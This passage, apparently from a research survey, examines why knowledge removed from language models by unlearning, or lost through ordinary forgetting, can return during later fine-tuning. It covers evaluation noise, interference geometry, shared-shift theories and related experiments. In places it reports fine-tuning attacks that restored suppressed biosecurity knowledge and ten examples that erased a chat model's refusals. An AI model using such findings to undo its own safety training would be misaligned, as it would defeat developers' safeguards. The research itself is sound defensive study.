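An accuracy of *a* measured on *N* questions has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*), which is about 0.02 for 600 questions at 50% accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Data noise comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction noise comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, comparing them question by question cancels much of the data noise, because some questions are hard for all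 of them. Prediction noise remains, but averaging reduces it. In Wang's example of two training runs on a coding benchmark, averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found a range of 1.7 percentage points on a science test over the last 30 pretraining checkpoints of models with a billion weights. Fine-tuning a damaged model may well be less stable than pretraining.

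Picking the highest checkpoint can turn measurement noise into a false peak. Suppose a model's true accuracy never changes and is measured at 21 checkpoints, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.02. The largest of the 21 errors is on average 1.89 standard errors above zero, so the expected peak is about 0.038 above the true accuracy. The last reading is not biased in this way, so accuracy will seem to fall by 0.038 on average from the peak to the end. The peak will come before the last checkpoint in 20 cases out of 21. If unlearning had lowered accuracy by 40 points, the apparent fall would be about 0.09 in normalised recovery.

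The bias grows with the number of checkpoints, from about 0.017 with three readings to 0.050 with a hundred. Asking the same questions at every checkpoint reduces it, because errors common to all checkpoints move the whole curve up or down. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the bias with 21 readings halves to 0.019.

Splitting the questions in half at random fixes this. The experimenter picks the best checkpoint on one half, then scores that checkpoint and the last one on the other half. Luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so a flat curve will show no fall on average. Questions that share a source text or a prompt should stay in the same half. Each half has a larger standard error, about 0.028 in this example, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision. The method slightly underestimates a real peak, because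 noise will sometimes make a nearby checkpoint score higher than the true best one on the half used for picking.

Splitting the questions can't correct for luck in the training run. A model may really be better at step 900 because of the order in which it saw the data, and it will then do well on both halves. Only repeated runs with different random seeds can show whether the peak is typical, and the differences between seeds can be large. When Qi and colleagues ran three published attacks on TAR five times each, the best run of each attack restored biosecurity accuracy to more than 60%, although the original evaluation had reported that two of them failed completely. In Sheikh's experiments, the extra loss from repeated solutions ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across sets of problems and training runs. With several seeds, an experimenter can choose the peak step from some of the runs and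 measure the fall in the others.

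## Why can training on unrelated material first revive old knowledge and then lose it?

Some peaks may survive all of these checks. The oldest explanation for them comes from interference theory, which studies how learning one thing disrupts memory for another. The theory grew out of experiments on people and very small neural networks, in which old knowledge faded through ordinary forgetting or random damage rather than deliberate removal.

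### Interference in people and in networks

Psychologists call the disruption of older memories by newer ones retroactive interference. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) used several versions of a standard experiment on it. People learn a list of word pairs such as "knee–bone", then a second list in which some cues have a new partner, such as "knee–bend". They are then worse at recalling the first partners of these cues than the partners of cues that appeared only once.

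This interference often fades with time. Cox and colleagues found it when they tested people right after the second list, but not when they tested people a day later. They cite an older experiment by Koppenaal, with delays from one minute to a week. People recalled the first list less well than the second at delays under 24 hours, and about equally well after that. The pattern resembles spontaneous recovery, Pavlov's name for the return of an extinguished conditioned response after a rest.

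But the old memories may not have grown stronger. In one theory, memories of both lists fade, and the newer ones start out stronger, until both are about equally weak. In another, the test situation gradually becomes less like the one in which people learned the second list, so the second list competes less with the first.

Neural networks have a harsher version of this problem, called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task can destroy performance on an old one. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces it to the way networks spread each memory over many weights that also store other memories, which is also what lets them generalise and cope with damaged input. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models forget in this way too. But a network's weights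 don't change between training sessions, so old knowledge can return only through further training, not through waiting.

### A path that passes close to the old weights

In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) argued that training on almost anything can revive old knowledge for a while. Their half-serious example is a student who has forgotten some French and has an exam tomorrow. If French and unicycling used the same connections in the brain, briefly learning to unicycle should improve the student's French.

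Harvey and Stone treat a network with *n* weights as a point in *n*-dimensional space. At point A, the network performs the old task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights to point B, at a distance *r* from A. Training on a new task then moves them in a straight line towards C, a point that solves the new task and lies at a distance *d* from A. They assume that performance on the old task gets worse as the distance from A grows, so it will improve for a time if the line from B to C passes closer to A than B is.

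If C is closer to A than B is, the path has to approach A at first. If C is further away, the path approaches A at first only when cos φ is less than *r*/*d*, where φ is the angle at A between the directions of B and C. If C is twice as far from A as B is, for example, the path approaches A at first unless φ is 60 degrees or less. When B lies in a random direction from A, the angle is that small a third of the time in a plane, a quarter of the time in three dimensions and about 6% of the time in ten. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so cos φ is close to zero and the path almost always approaches A at first.

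Harvey and Stone calculated how likely the approach is, but not how large it is or how long it lasts. Both follow from their assumptions if we take the directions of B and C to be exactly perpendicular, which is close to the typical case in many dimensions. After a fraction *s* of the path from B to C, the displacement from A is (1 − *s*) times the displacement of B plus *s* times the displacement of C. By Pythagoras, the distance D from A satisfies

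D(s)² = (1 − s)²r² + s²d²

The derivative with respect to *s* is −2(1 − s)r² + 2sd². It is negative at the start and reaches zero at

s = r² / (r² + d²)

which is the point of closest approach. Setting D² equal to r² shows that the weights are back at their starting distance at exactly twice that value of *s*. From then on they are further from A than when training on the new task began.

For example, suppose *r* is 7, the average displacement in one of Harvey and Stone's experiments. They do not report the distance to C, so *d* = 14 is an arbitrary choice. The distance from A, *D*, falls from 7 to 6.26 a fifth of the way along the path, returns to 7 at two fifths, and ends at 14. If the loss of performance is proportional to squared distance, normalised recovery is 1 − *D*²/*r*². It peaks at *r*²/(*r*² + *d*²), or 0.2 in this example, and then turns negative.

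The table shows what happens as C moves further away, with *r* fixed at 7.

| Distance from A to C | Closest distance to A | Share of path at closest point | Share of path at return to 7 | Peak normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.95 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 14 | 6.26 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 35 | 6.86 | 3.8% | 7.7% | 0.04 |
| 70 | 6.97 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.01 |

A large number of dimensions makes it almost certain that the weights will move closer to A, but not that they will move much closer. When C is ten times as far from A as B is, the weights get only 0.5% closer. A peak recovery of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from noise on a test with a few hundred questions. The recovery would also end after 2% of the path, quite possibly before the first checkpoint. Because that 2% is measured in distance, a high learning rate early in the run would fit the peak into even fewer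 training steps.

### Two experiments on small networks

Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. They trained it for 1,300 epochs on the old task, 100 random pairs of binary patterns. They then displaced the weights, trained the network on five new pairs for 50 epochs, and tracked its error on the original 100.

In the first experiment, training for 400 epochs on five interfering pairs displaced the weights. The interfering pairs and the new pairs came from 20 small sets, which gave 380 combinations. After one epoch on the new pairs, performance on the old task had improved in 241 of the 380 runs (63%). After the fifth epoch, fewer than half the runs were still better than at the start.

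In the second experiment, they added a random vector of length 7 to the weights, matching the average displacement in the first experiment. Performance on the old task improved in 248 runs (65%) after one epoch, and a majority remained better throughout the 50 epochs.

Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to the direction of the displacement. Only a random vector can be expected to be unrelated to the direction of the new training. In the first experiment, both rounds of training used random pairs of the same kind, so they may well have pushed the weights in partly the same direction. That would make φ smaller and shorten or prevent the approach. Suppression followed by fine-tuning resembles the first experiment more than the second, because training causes both movements.

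Even the second result is much weaker than the theory predicts. The network had about 2,000 weights, and in that many dimensions a randomly displaced network should almost always approach A. A success rate of 65% would fit the geometry only if C were more than a hundred times as far from A as B was. That is hard to believe, because 400 epochs of training on five pairs had moved the weights by only about 7. Harvey and Stone accept that the effect is weaker than predicted and attribute this to their simplified assumptions.

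The 380 runs all started from one trained network and reused the same 20 sets of pairs, so they provide less evidence than 380 independent trials would. The published graphs also show how many runs improved, but not by how much.

Harvey and Stone credit Geoffrey Hinton with a rival explanation. Training on the new pairs might make the network's outputs less extreme, which can reduce squared error even on material the network has never seen, much as a forecaster who knows little does better by staying close to the average. If so, part of the improvement did not come from memory. Running the same training on a network that had never learned the old task would have shown how much, but Harvey and Stone report no such control.

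### Relearning part of the old material

A related effect is larger and better established. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, used the same kind of network and the same 100 random pairs. They trained the network on five new pairs, which interfered with the originals, and then retrained it on half of the originals. Early in retraining, performance on the other half improved almost as much. This held even when they retrained on only ten of the original pairs. Deeb and Roger's experiments on suppressed facts in language models have the same design.

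The explanation is again geometric. Interference displaces weights that all the old pairs share, and retraining on any of the pairs pushes those weights back towards their old values. Hinton and Plaut worked out the expected size of the effect for a network without hidden units after random damage. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the directions in which two random pairs push the weights have an expected cosine of 0.25. When 50 pairs are in training, the initial improvement on an untrained pair, relative to a trained one, is

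(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

With ten pairs in training, the same formula gives 0.77. Transfer from one pair to another depends on how much their inputs overlap. For inputs that average zero, two random patterns are nearly perpendicular in a large network, and the transfer is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Transfer also weakens as retraining proceeds, because more and more of the remaining displacement lies in directions that the retrained pairs do not affect.

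Hinton and Plaut also built a network whose recovery was meant to be temporary. Each connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. Briefly rehearsing a few old pairs set the fast weights to cancel the interference from newer learning, and the whole old set came back. Once the fast weights had decayed, the newer knowledge returned. Ordinary language models have no fast weights, so if recovered knowledge fades in them, this decay cannot be the reason. Hinton and Plaut's explanation of the rise, however, also applies to networks with one weight per connection.

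Improvement on untrained items could also be plain generalisation. To distinguish recovery from generalisation, Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, tested whether the improvement depended on the original learning. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery even without generalisation. They also found that recovery was greater when the weights as a whole moved further back towards their original values. This supports Harvey and Stone's link between distance and performance, at least in small networks.

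In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved theorems about this effect in linear networks, which have no hidden units. The network has *n* weights for each output and learns two sets of associations, with n₁ and n₂ members, where n₁ + n₂ is at most *n*. Random noise, equally likely in every direction, then damages the weights, and the network relearns only the second set. They showed that this relearning is more likely to improve performance on the first set than to worsen it. The probability of improvement approaches 1 in large networks if both sets grow in proportion to the number of weights.

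They also derived the expected size of the improvement. With the scaling they use, the noise causes an average squared error of 1 per association, and relearning n₂ associations removes n₂/n of the error on the rest, where n is the number of weights. In a network with 100 weights and 100 associations, relearning 90 therefore removes 90% of the error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights, it would remove only 9%. This recovery lasts because the weights that suit the relearned set can also suit the rest. There is some evidence for the effect in people. Participants who had learned a scrambled keyboard and partly forgotten it did better on all the letters after relearning some of them, but other human studies have not found the effect.

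Stone and Jupp proved that when a network learns an unrelated new set instead of relearning the second set, the expected improvement on the old associations is smaller. Training on the new set overwrites some of the random damage, which helps as much on average as relearning would. But it also moves the weights to values that suit the new set rather than the old one, and the resulting loss grows with the square of that shift. The old associations improve on average only if the damage was large compared with the shift.

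A linear network gives the same kind of curve as the distance derivation. Along a straight path, its squared error on the old associations is a quadratic function of *s*, so the error can fall and then rise, but it can't fall again after that.

### When relearning makes the rest worse

Recovery in these networks depends on how the forgetting happened. In a second paper, *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp replaced the random noise with decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero by the same proportion. After this decay, relearning the second set worsens performance on the first set on average. In large networks, it almost always does so if the data meet mild conditions.

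This happens because a network with shrunken weights gives the right answers at reduced strength. If every weight keeps a fraction *k* of its value, each output is *k* times its correct value, and the squared error is proportional to (1 − k)². Relearning the second set restores only the part of the weights that the second set determines. For random associations, this part has no systematic relation to the right answers in the first set, so restoring it adds a new error without removing the old one.

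In Stone and Jupp's simulation of a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, the average loss per association was close to the predicted (1 − k)². This loss is as large as the error from the decay itself, so if all the weights had fallen to half their values, the error on the first set would have risen from about 0.25 to about 0.5. The theorem also covers weights that grow by a common factor, so the loss comes from displacement along the line through the old solution and zero, not from decay as such.

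Although no common unlearning method simply scales all the weights down, the two theorems show that how far the weights have moved doesn't determine whether later training will revive old knowledge. Two networks can be equally far from their original weights and respond to the same relearning in opposite ways.

### The assumptions in a large language model

Fine-tuning moves a model along a curved path, as Harvey and Stone acknowledged for their own network. This is probably the least serious problem, because the initial approach depends only on the first part of the path, and a curved path can still pass close to A. The recovery curve would lose its exact symmetry, so recovery need not end at exactly twice the time of the peak.

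The link between distance and performance is weaker. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that large models tolerate random changes to their weights up to a certain size with almost no loss of performance, but collapse when the changes are larger. Much smaller changes do serious damage in the worst directions. A model can therefore move closer to its original weights without improving, or recover a great deal from a very small move. If suppression has left the weights just outside the region where the old knowledge works, even the 0.5% move toward the original weights shown in the table might be enough to bring it back.

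Suppression also violates the assumption that B lies in a random direction from A. Gradient ascent picks a direction that increases the loss on the forget set, and RMU alters three chosen layers. Harvey and Stone warned that the effect could weaken if the displacement is confined to fewer dimensions, but that is unlikely to matter much here, since three layers of a large model still contain millions of weights. The direction matters more, because suppression moves the model along directions that especially harm the old knowledge. Later training that happens to push back along them could restore far more than random geometry suggests. In small networks trained on logical formulas, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, found that fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back along the path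 of the erasure, which random drift would not do.

The new data are rarely independent of the old knowledge, because almost any fine-tuning text shares its language, grammar and question format with the suppressed material. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a shared sentence form was enough to bring back suppressed names. This kind of recovery does not depend on high-dimensional geometry.

The most serious difficulty is that Harvey and Stone's argument needs C to be chosen without regard to B. Many different settings of the weights can solve the same task, and Harvey and Stone conceded that training may move the weights toward the nearest solution. A pretrained language model usually has to change very little to fit a new dataset, so the solution it finds will depend heavily on where it started. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance *x* from B in a direction perpendicular to the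 line between A and B. The squared distance from A is then r² + x², which only grows as *x* increases, so the weights never get closer to A, however many dimensions the model has.

In Stone and Jupp's linear network, training also leads to the nearest solution, but it changes the weights only along directions that appear in the new inputs. Along those directions, the new data determine the final weights regardless of the starting point, so training overwrites the old damage there and leaves it in place in all other directions. Random damage is spread evenly over all *n* directions, so *m* new associations can remove at most about *m*/*n* of the squared distance from A. For example, five new associations in a network with 100 weights per output could remove 5% at best. This count doesn't carry over directly to a deep network, where one example affects many layers and outputs, but it suggests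 that a small, narrow dataset will leave most random damage in place.

An experiment with a real language model also gives little support to the idea that training on unrelated material generally revives old knowledge. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on 100 documents for five epochs. This tests ordinary forgetting, since nothing was deliberately suppressed. When the other 99 documents were shuffled in every epoch, the loss on the first document kept rising, with no visible dip, until the model saw it again.

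When the documents came in the same order every time, the loss on a document began to fall shortly before that document came up again. The model was recovering old material while training on other documents, but the effect depended on the repeated order and appeared only in large enough models. Harvey and Stone's argument involves neither condition.

The peaks in deliberately suppressed models don't clearly fit the argument either. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, the fine-tuning data named other books by the same authors, so the rise resembles Hinton and Plaut's relearning more than unicycling. In the VAA run on Qwen3, the training data directly taught the harmful behaviour.

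Researchers who suppressed a model's knowledge themselves can test the geometric explanation directly, because they still have the original weights. At every checkpoint, they would need to record the model's distance from those weights and its accuracy on the forget set. If the explanation is right, the distance should shrink as accuracy rises and grow again as accuracy falls. If accuracy recovers while the model moves steadily away from its original weights, the recovery must have another cause.

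## How can the same new facts hide, restore and then erode old ones?

Palit and colleagues describe a cause of recovery that doesn't require the model as a whole to move back towards its original weights. In their experiments, a model that trains only on new facts stops recalling a set of old ones, regains many of them during the same training, and then slowly loses them again. They call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Nobody tried to suppress the old facts, so this is ordinary forgetting. But from its lowest point onwards, recall of the old facts rises and then falls, like the peaked curves in some suppression experiments.

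### The experiment with invented people

The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute, they split the possible values at random into two halves, then drew the values for the 2,000 people in group A from one half and those for the 2,000 people in group B from the other. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on both groups until it recalled every fact. From then on, they trained it only on 500 new people.

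The outcome depended on where the new answers came from. When they came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of group B held up fairly well, but recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. It then partly recovered before declining to 29% by step 1,200.

That network lacked the feed-forward blocks that most language models have. With them added, recall of group A fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and then fell to 75%. If we treat the lowest point as the suppressed level, normalised recovery peaks at 0.85 and ends at 0.47.

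### A simple memory that behaves the same way

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a small network that maps a key (a subject and an attribute) to an answer. The network reproduces all three phases if the keys share a component, the new answers lie in one region, and it contains a normalisation layer.

The key for fact *i* is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a direction common to all facts, e_i is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the keys have a common part because all birthplace facts use similar sentences. The random parts are almost perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α.

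The memory has 32 possible answers, again split into two halves. Group A uses one half, while group B and the new facts use the other. The network multiplies a key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, which the normalisation layer rescales to a fixed length. A second matrix, the readout, then turns the rescaled state into a score for each answer.

### Why the old facts disappear together

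A training step on one new fact changes W₁, and so moves the hidden state of every key that overlaps with the new one. Write δ_b for the gradient of new fact *b*'s loss with respect to its hidden state, and *n* for the number of new facts. The hidden state h_a of an old fact then moves at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. To a good approximation, every old fact moves in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift.

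The average gradient is large at first because the new facts share a correction. Pretraining covered both halves of the answers, so the network spreads its guesses about unfamiliar people over both, but all the new answers lie in one half. Training on each new fact therefore pushes probability towards that half. The corrections that differ from fact to fact mostly cancel out in the average.

The common correction also takes effect much faster than the model learns any single fact. A new fact's own gradient enters its hidden state with weight 1/*n*, while the average gradient enters every state with weight α. In the main simulations, *n* was 128 and α was 0.5, so the average gradient had 64 times the weight.

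The shift raises the scores of the new half's answers for every old fact. Group A's correct answers lie in the other half, so they fall below wrong answers from the new half, but the ranking within A's half barely changes. At the lowest point, the network answered only 17% of group A's questions correctly, but it ranked the correct answer first within A's half for 93% of the group's questions. Group B mostly avoids this drop because its correct answers are in the half whose scores rise.

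### Why the shift goes away again

The normalisation layer explains the recovery. Let *s* be the distance that the average old hidden state has moved, and σ the length of the part of a new fact's hidden state that is specific to that fact. Two further quantities, called margins, are averages over the new facts. The shared margin γ_sh is the extra score that the shared direction gives the correct answer, compared with the network's current prediction. The individual margin γ_ind is the same quantity for the fact-specific parts. With *d* for the number of dimensions,

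ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Everything except the bracket σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive, so the bracket decides whether the shift grows or shrinks.

At the start, γ_sh is positive because moving towards the correct half improves the predictions. It soon falls close to zero because the shared direction can't distinguish between the answers in that half. Meanwhile, γ_ind is negative because the fact-specific parts strongly favour wrong answers. Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden state, so a larger shift makes these fact-specific parts smaller. This lowers the loss, so the shift keeps growing.

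Once the network has learned the individual facts, their specific parts point to the correct answers and γ_ind turns positive. A large shift now masks correct information, so gradient descent reduces it. The shift shrinks for both old and new facts, and the network can read out group A's answers again.

Suppose σ = 1, s = 2 and γ_sh = 0.1. If γ_ind is −1, the bracket is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 and the shift grows. If γ_ind is +1, the bracket is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 and the shift shrinks towards σγ_sh/γ_ind = 0.1. In practice the shift stops shrinking before it reaches 0.1, because both margins approach zero as the errors on the new facts vanish.

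The equation assumes that *s* and σ are the same for every new fact. A fuller version without this assumption matched the simulated shift to within 1% of its range. It used margins measured during the run, so it confirms what drives the shift but doesn't predict the curve in advance.

Changing any one ingredient changes the curve as expected from the equation. A smaller α slows the collapse, and removing the shared component leaves only gradual forgetting. The same happens when the new answers come from both halves. The old states still move together almost as far, but the push towards the new answers' half is ten times weaker. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reduce the shift, so the old facts collapse and never return.

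### Why recovery is incomplete and erosion follows

Each old hidden state also drifts separately, depending on how its key overlaps with the new ones. Nothing corrects this drift, so it accumulates for as long as the new facts produce errors. It comes from learning particular new facts, unlike the drift that random noise in training can cause. When the network got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

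The readout also keeps some bias towards the new answers. Freezing it during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Preventing the collapse does not stop the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training step, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after normal training. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. An early test would therefore greatly overstate the lasting benefit of either change.

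### Tests in the transformer

The simple memory was built to contain the three ingredients, so interventions on the transformer provide stronger evidence. For every group A fact, the researchers recorded how the answer scores had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged this change over all facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from the scores. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. In the version with feed-forward blocks, the subtraction raised accuracy at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

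The reverse experiment, which kept only the average change, also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than in the real run. The average change brings many old facts close to being wrong, and their individual drift then makes them wrong. Both therefore contribute to the collapse, but only the drift causes the later erosion.

The timing depends on how well the model has learned the new facts. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point in recall of the old facts moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. This range is not a general threshold, because with 125 new people instead of 500, recall of the old facts didn't start to return until the model knew 89% of the new ones. In the simple memory, the shift peaked when γ_ind turned positive, however many new facts there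 were.

Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. The equation doesn't predict this because it treats training as continuous, so the learning rate changes only how fast training proceeds. The collapse was shallower with fewer new facts. In the transformer with feed-forward blocks, recall of the old facts never fell below 90% when the new facts covered 125 or 250 people, so a small fine-tuning set may produce almost no visible collapse.

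### Old facts in a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then studied OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 real-world facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real but little-known products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token (a word or part of a word) as the answer to a tracked fact.

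This account predicts different results for the two datasets. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model's predictions have reached the right group of answers. The name of a car model does suggest a carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training should not undo the shift.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% in both runs, because training on statements of fact made the model more likely to give an answer at all. In the run with invented people, recall then fell to 28% at step 80, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then eroded. In the run with real products, it fell after the initial rise and kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

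The researchers next tested whether a shared change in the weights was responsible. The change in a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The largest piece is called the top singular direction. At each evaluation, they removed this piece from the change in every weight matrix in the transformer blocks, tested the edited model, and then restored the weights before training continued. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size.

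| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

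The top direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change, but removing it restored most of the lost facts. So even with real products, much of the lasting decline came from the model losing access to facts it still stored.

The edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. The researchers tested that explanation because the edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts. They compared edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. When both recalled 66%, the edited model's advantage was smaller, at 79% to 72%.

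The random control is a fairly weak comparison, because removing a random direction from a large matrix hardly affects the model's calculations. Removing the second-largest direction would be a stricter test. The explanation for the products is also less certain than the result, because the product facts had 407 different manufacturers as answers, while the answers about invented people came from pools of 66 entities, and the model learned the products much faster. Shuffling the manufacturers among the same products would show whether the clues in the names matter.

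Training alone produced a modest recovery in this model. At step 400 of the run with invented people, recall was ten points above its lowest level and far below the original 87%. Palit and colleagues expect normalisation to produce a weaker recovery on real data than in their simple memory.

A second pretrained model shows a similar early dip. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 others without replay. A comparison model had seen the same names and answers, but never paired. The first model's advantage over the comparison model on the taught facts fell sharply to its lowest level around steps 75 to 125, then partly recovered. With less frequent checkpoints, the minimum appeared to be at step 250.

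Zhou also retrained both models on the taught facts, starting from several checkpoints. At step 100, earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates needed to teach a fact from scratch. The benefit of earlier learning in the first few updates of retraining stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250, while the advantage in the models' answers fell and rebounded. This supports the distinction between access and storage, but Zhou didn't measure a common shift, so something else could have caused the rebound.

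In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B one fact followed by ten others. Training the model on varied examples of the later facts, instead of repeated statements, raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 percentage points. Varying the examples of the first fact made no clear difference. This fits the idea that what the new data have in common determines how much old knowledge they hide, although the experiment didn't test for a shared movement.

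### Similar recoveries with different causes

Continual learning researchers, who study how models learn a series of tasks, call a related pattern the stability gap. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested image classifiers after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, even with methods meant to prevent forgetting.

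Their explanation depends on those methods. When the new task starts, the network already fits the replayed old examples, so they produce almost no gradient and the new task's gradients dominate. Once performance on the old examples drops, their gradients grow and the network relearns them. Plain fine-tuning on new data has no gradients from old examples, so this explanation can't account for the recovery that Palit and colleagues found.

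Full access to old data doesn't remove the gap. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) tested agents on simple balancing tasks, keeping all earlier tasks in the training mix. With each of the four algorithms tested, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one new task was introduced, then partly or fully recovered. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models, whose scores on medical tasks first fell and then rose during further pretraining on medical text. The model's predictions of medical text improved throughout, so the scores didn't fall because it had failed to learn from that text.

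In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps and later rose only to about 20%. Yet when they retrained the final model on half of the original questions, it answered 96% of the other half correctly. They attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one form of this loss.

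Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in safety training. Ten examples that changed a chat model's identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten refusal examples restored it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography results, because ten examples might be enough to teach a chat model to refuse from scratch.

*Reawakening knowledge* found that when documents repeat in a fixed order, a model can start to recover a forgotten document before seeing it again, an effect called anticipatory recovery. The loss on the first of the 100 documents peaked when training reached about the sixtieth, and more than half of the forgetting had reversed by the time the first document came round again. The proposed explanation is that neighbouring documents come to have similar representations, so training on one also helps with the next. Palit and colleagues never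 showed the old facts again, so this can't explain their result.

### What would have to hold for deliberate suppression

The forgetting of facts described so far in this section came from ordinary fine-tuning. The account can explain a peak after unlearning only if unlearning can also hide many facts through one shared movement, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond "I don't know" to questions about invented authors. Adding a single direction to the models' activations then recovered 50% of the suppressed knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Other unlearning methods could behave differently, because training every forgotten question towards the same kind of reply may itself create a shared movement.

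The differences between individual facts must also survive, which may depend on how far the unlearning goes. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined mixtures of the weights from before and after unlearning. As the share of unlearned weights increased, the model first stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word, and its underlying knowledge declined only later. Light suppression may therefore hide the facts with a shared shift but leave them intact, while stronger unlearning damages them separately.

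The hardest condition to meet is that later fine-tuning must reduce the shift. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, training on the new facts creates a shift that also displaces those facts, so continuing to learn them eventually reduces it. Unlearning methods such as RMU aim to leave the activations for other material unchanged. If they succeed, the shift will not affect harmless new data, so training on those data will produce no gradient against it. New data that resemble the forget set might produce one. Any recovery would then depend on how precisely the unlearning had separated the new data from the forget set.

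Recall of the old facts falls after its peak only if the new data keeps producing errors that disturb those facts one by one. If the model learns the new data quickly, the errors disappear and recall could level off instead of falling.

Researchers who still have the original model can test this explanation. At each checkpoint of later fine-tuning, they can measure the average change in answer scores from the original model across the forget set, subtract it, and test recall again. If a common shift is hiding the facts, subtracting it should restore most of them before the later fine-tuning begins, and should help less as the model recovers. If recall then declines both with and without the subtraction, the later decline is erosion.

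## Why does ordinary fine-tuning undo a deliberate suppression?

Different pieces of knowledge share weights, so suppressing one tends to disturb others that the developer wanted to keep. Later fine-tuning on material that uses the disturbed knowledge repairs it, often by moving the shared weights back towards their old values, as in Hinton and Plaut's relearning experiments. This also brings back the suppressed knowledge. The repair depends on overlap between the new task and the old one, whereas Harvey and Stone's argument required the two tasks to be unrelated.

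Knowledge-graph models are useful for studying how fine-tuning undoes suppression, because researchers can trace a returning fact to particular weights. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) deliberately suppressed facts in these models and then continued training them on other facts.

### Deleted facts in a knowledge graph

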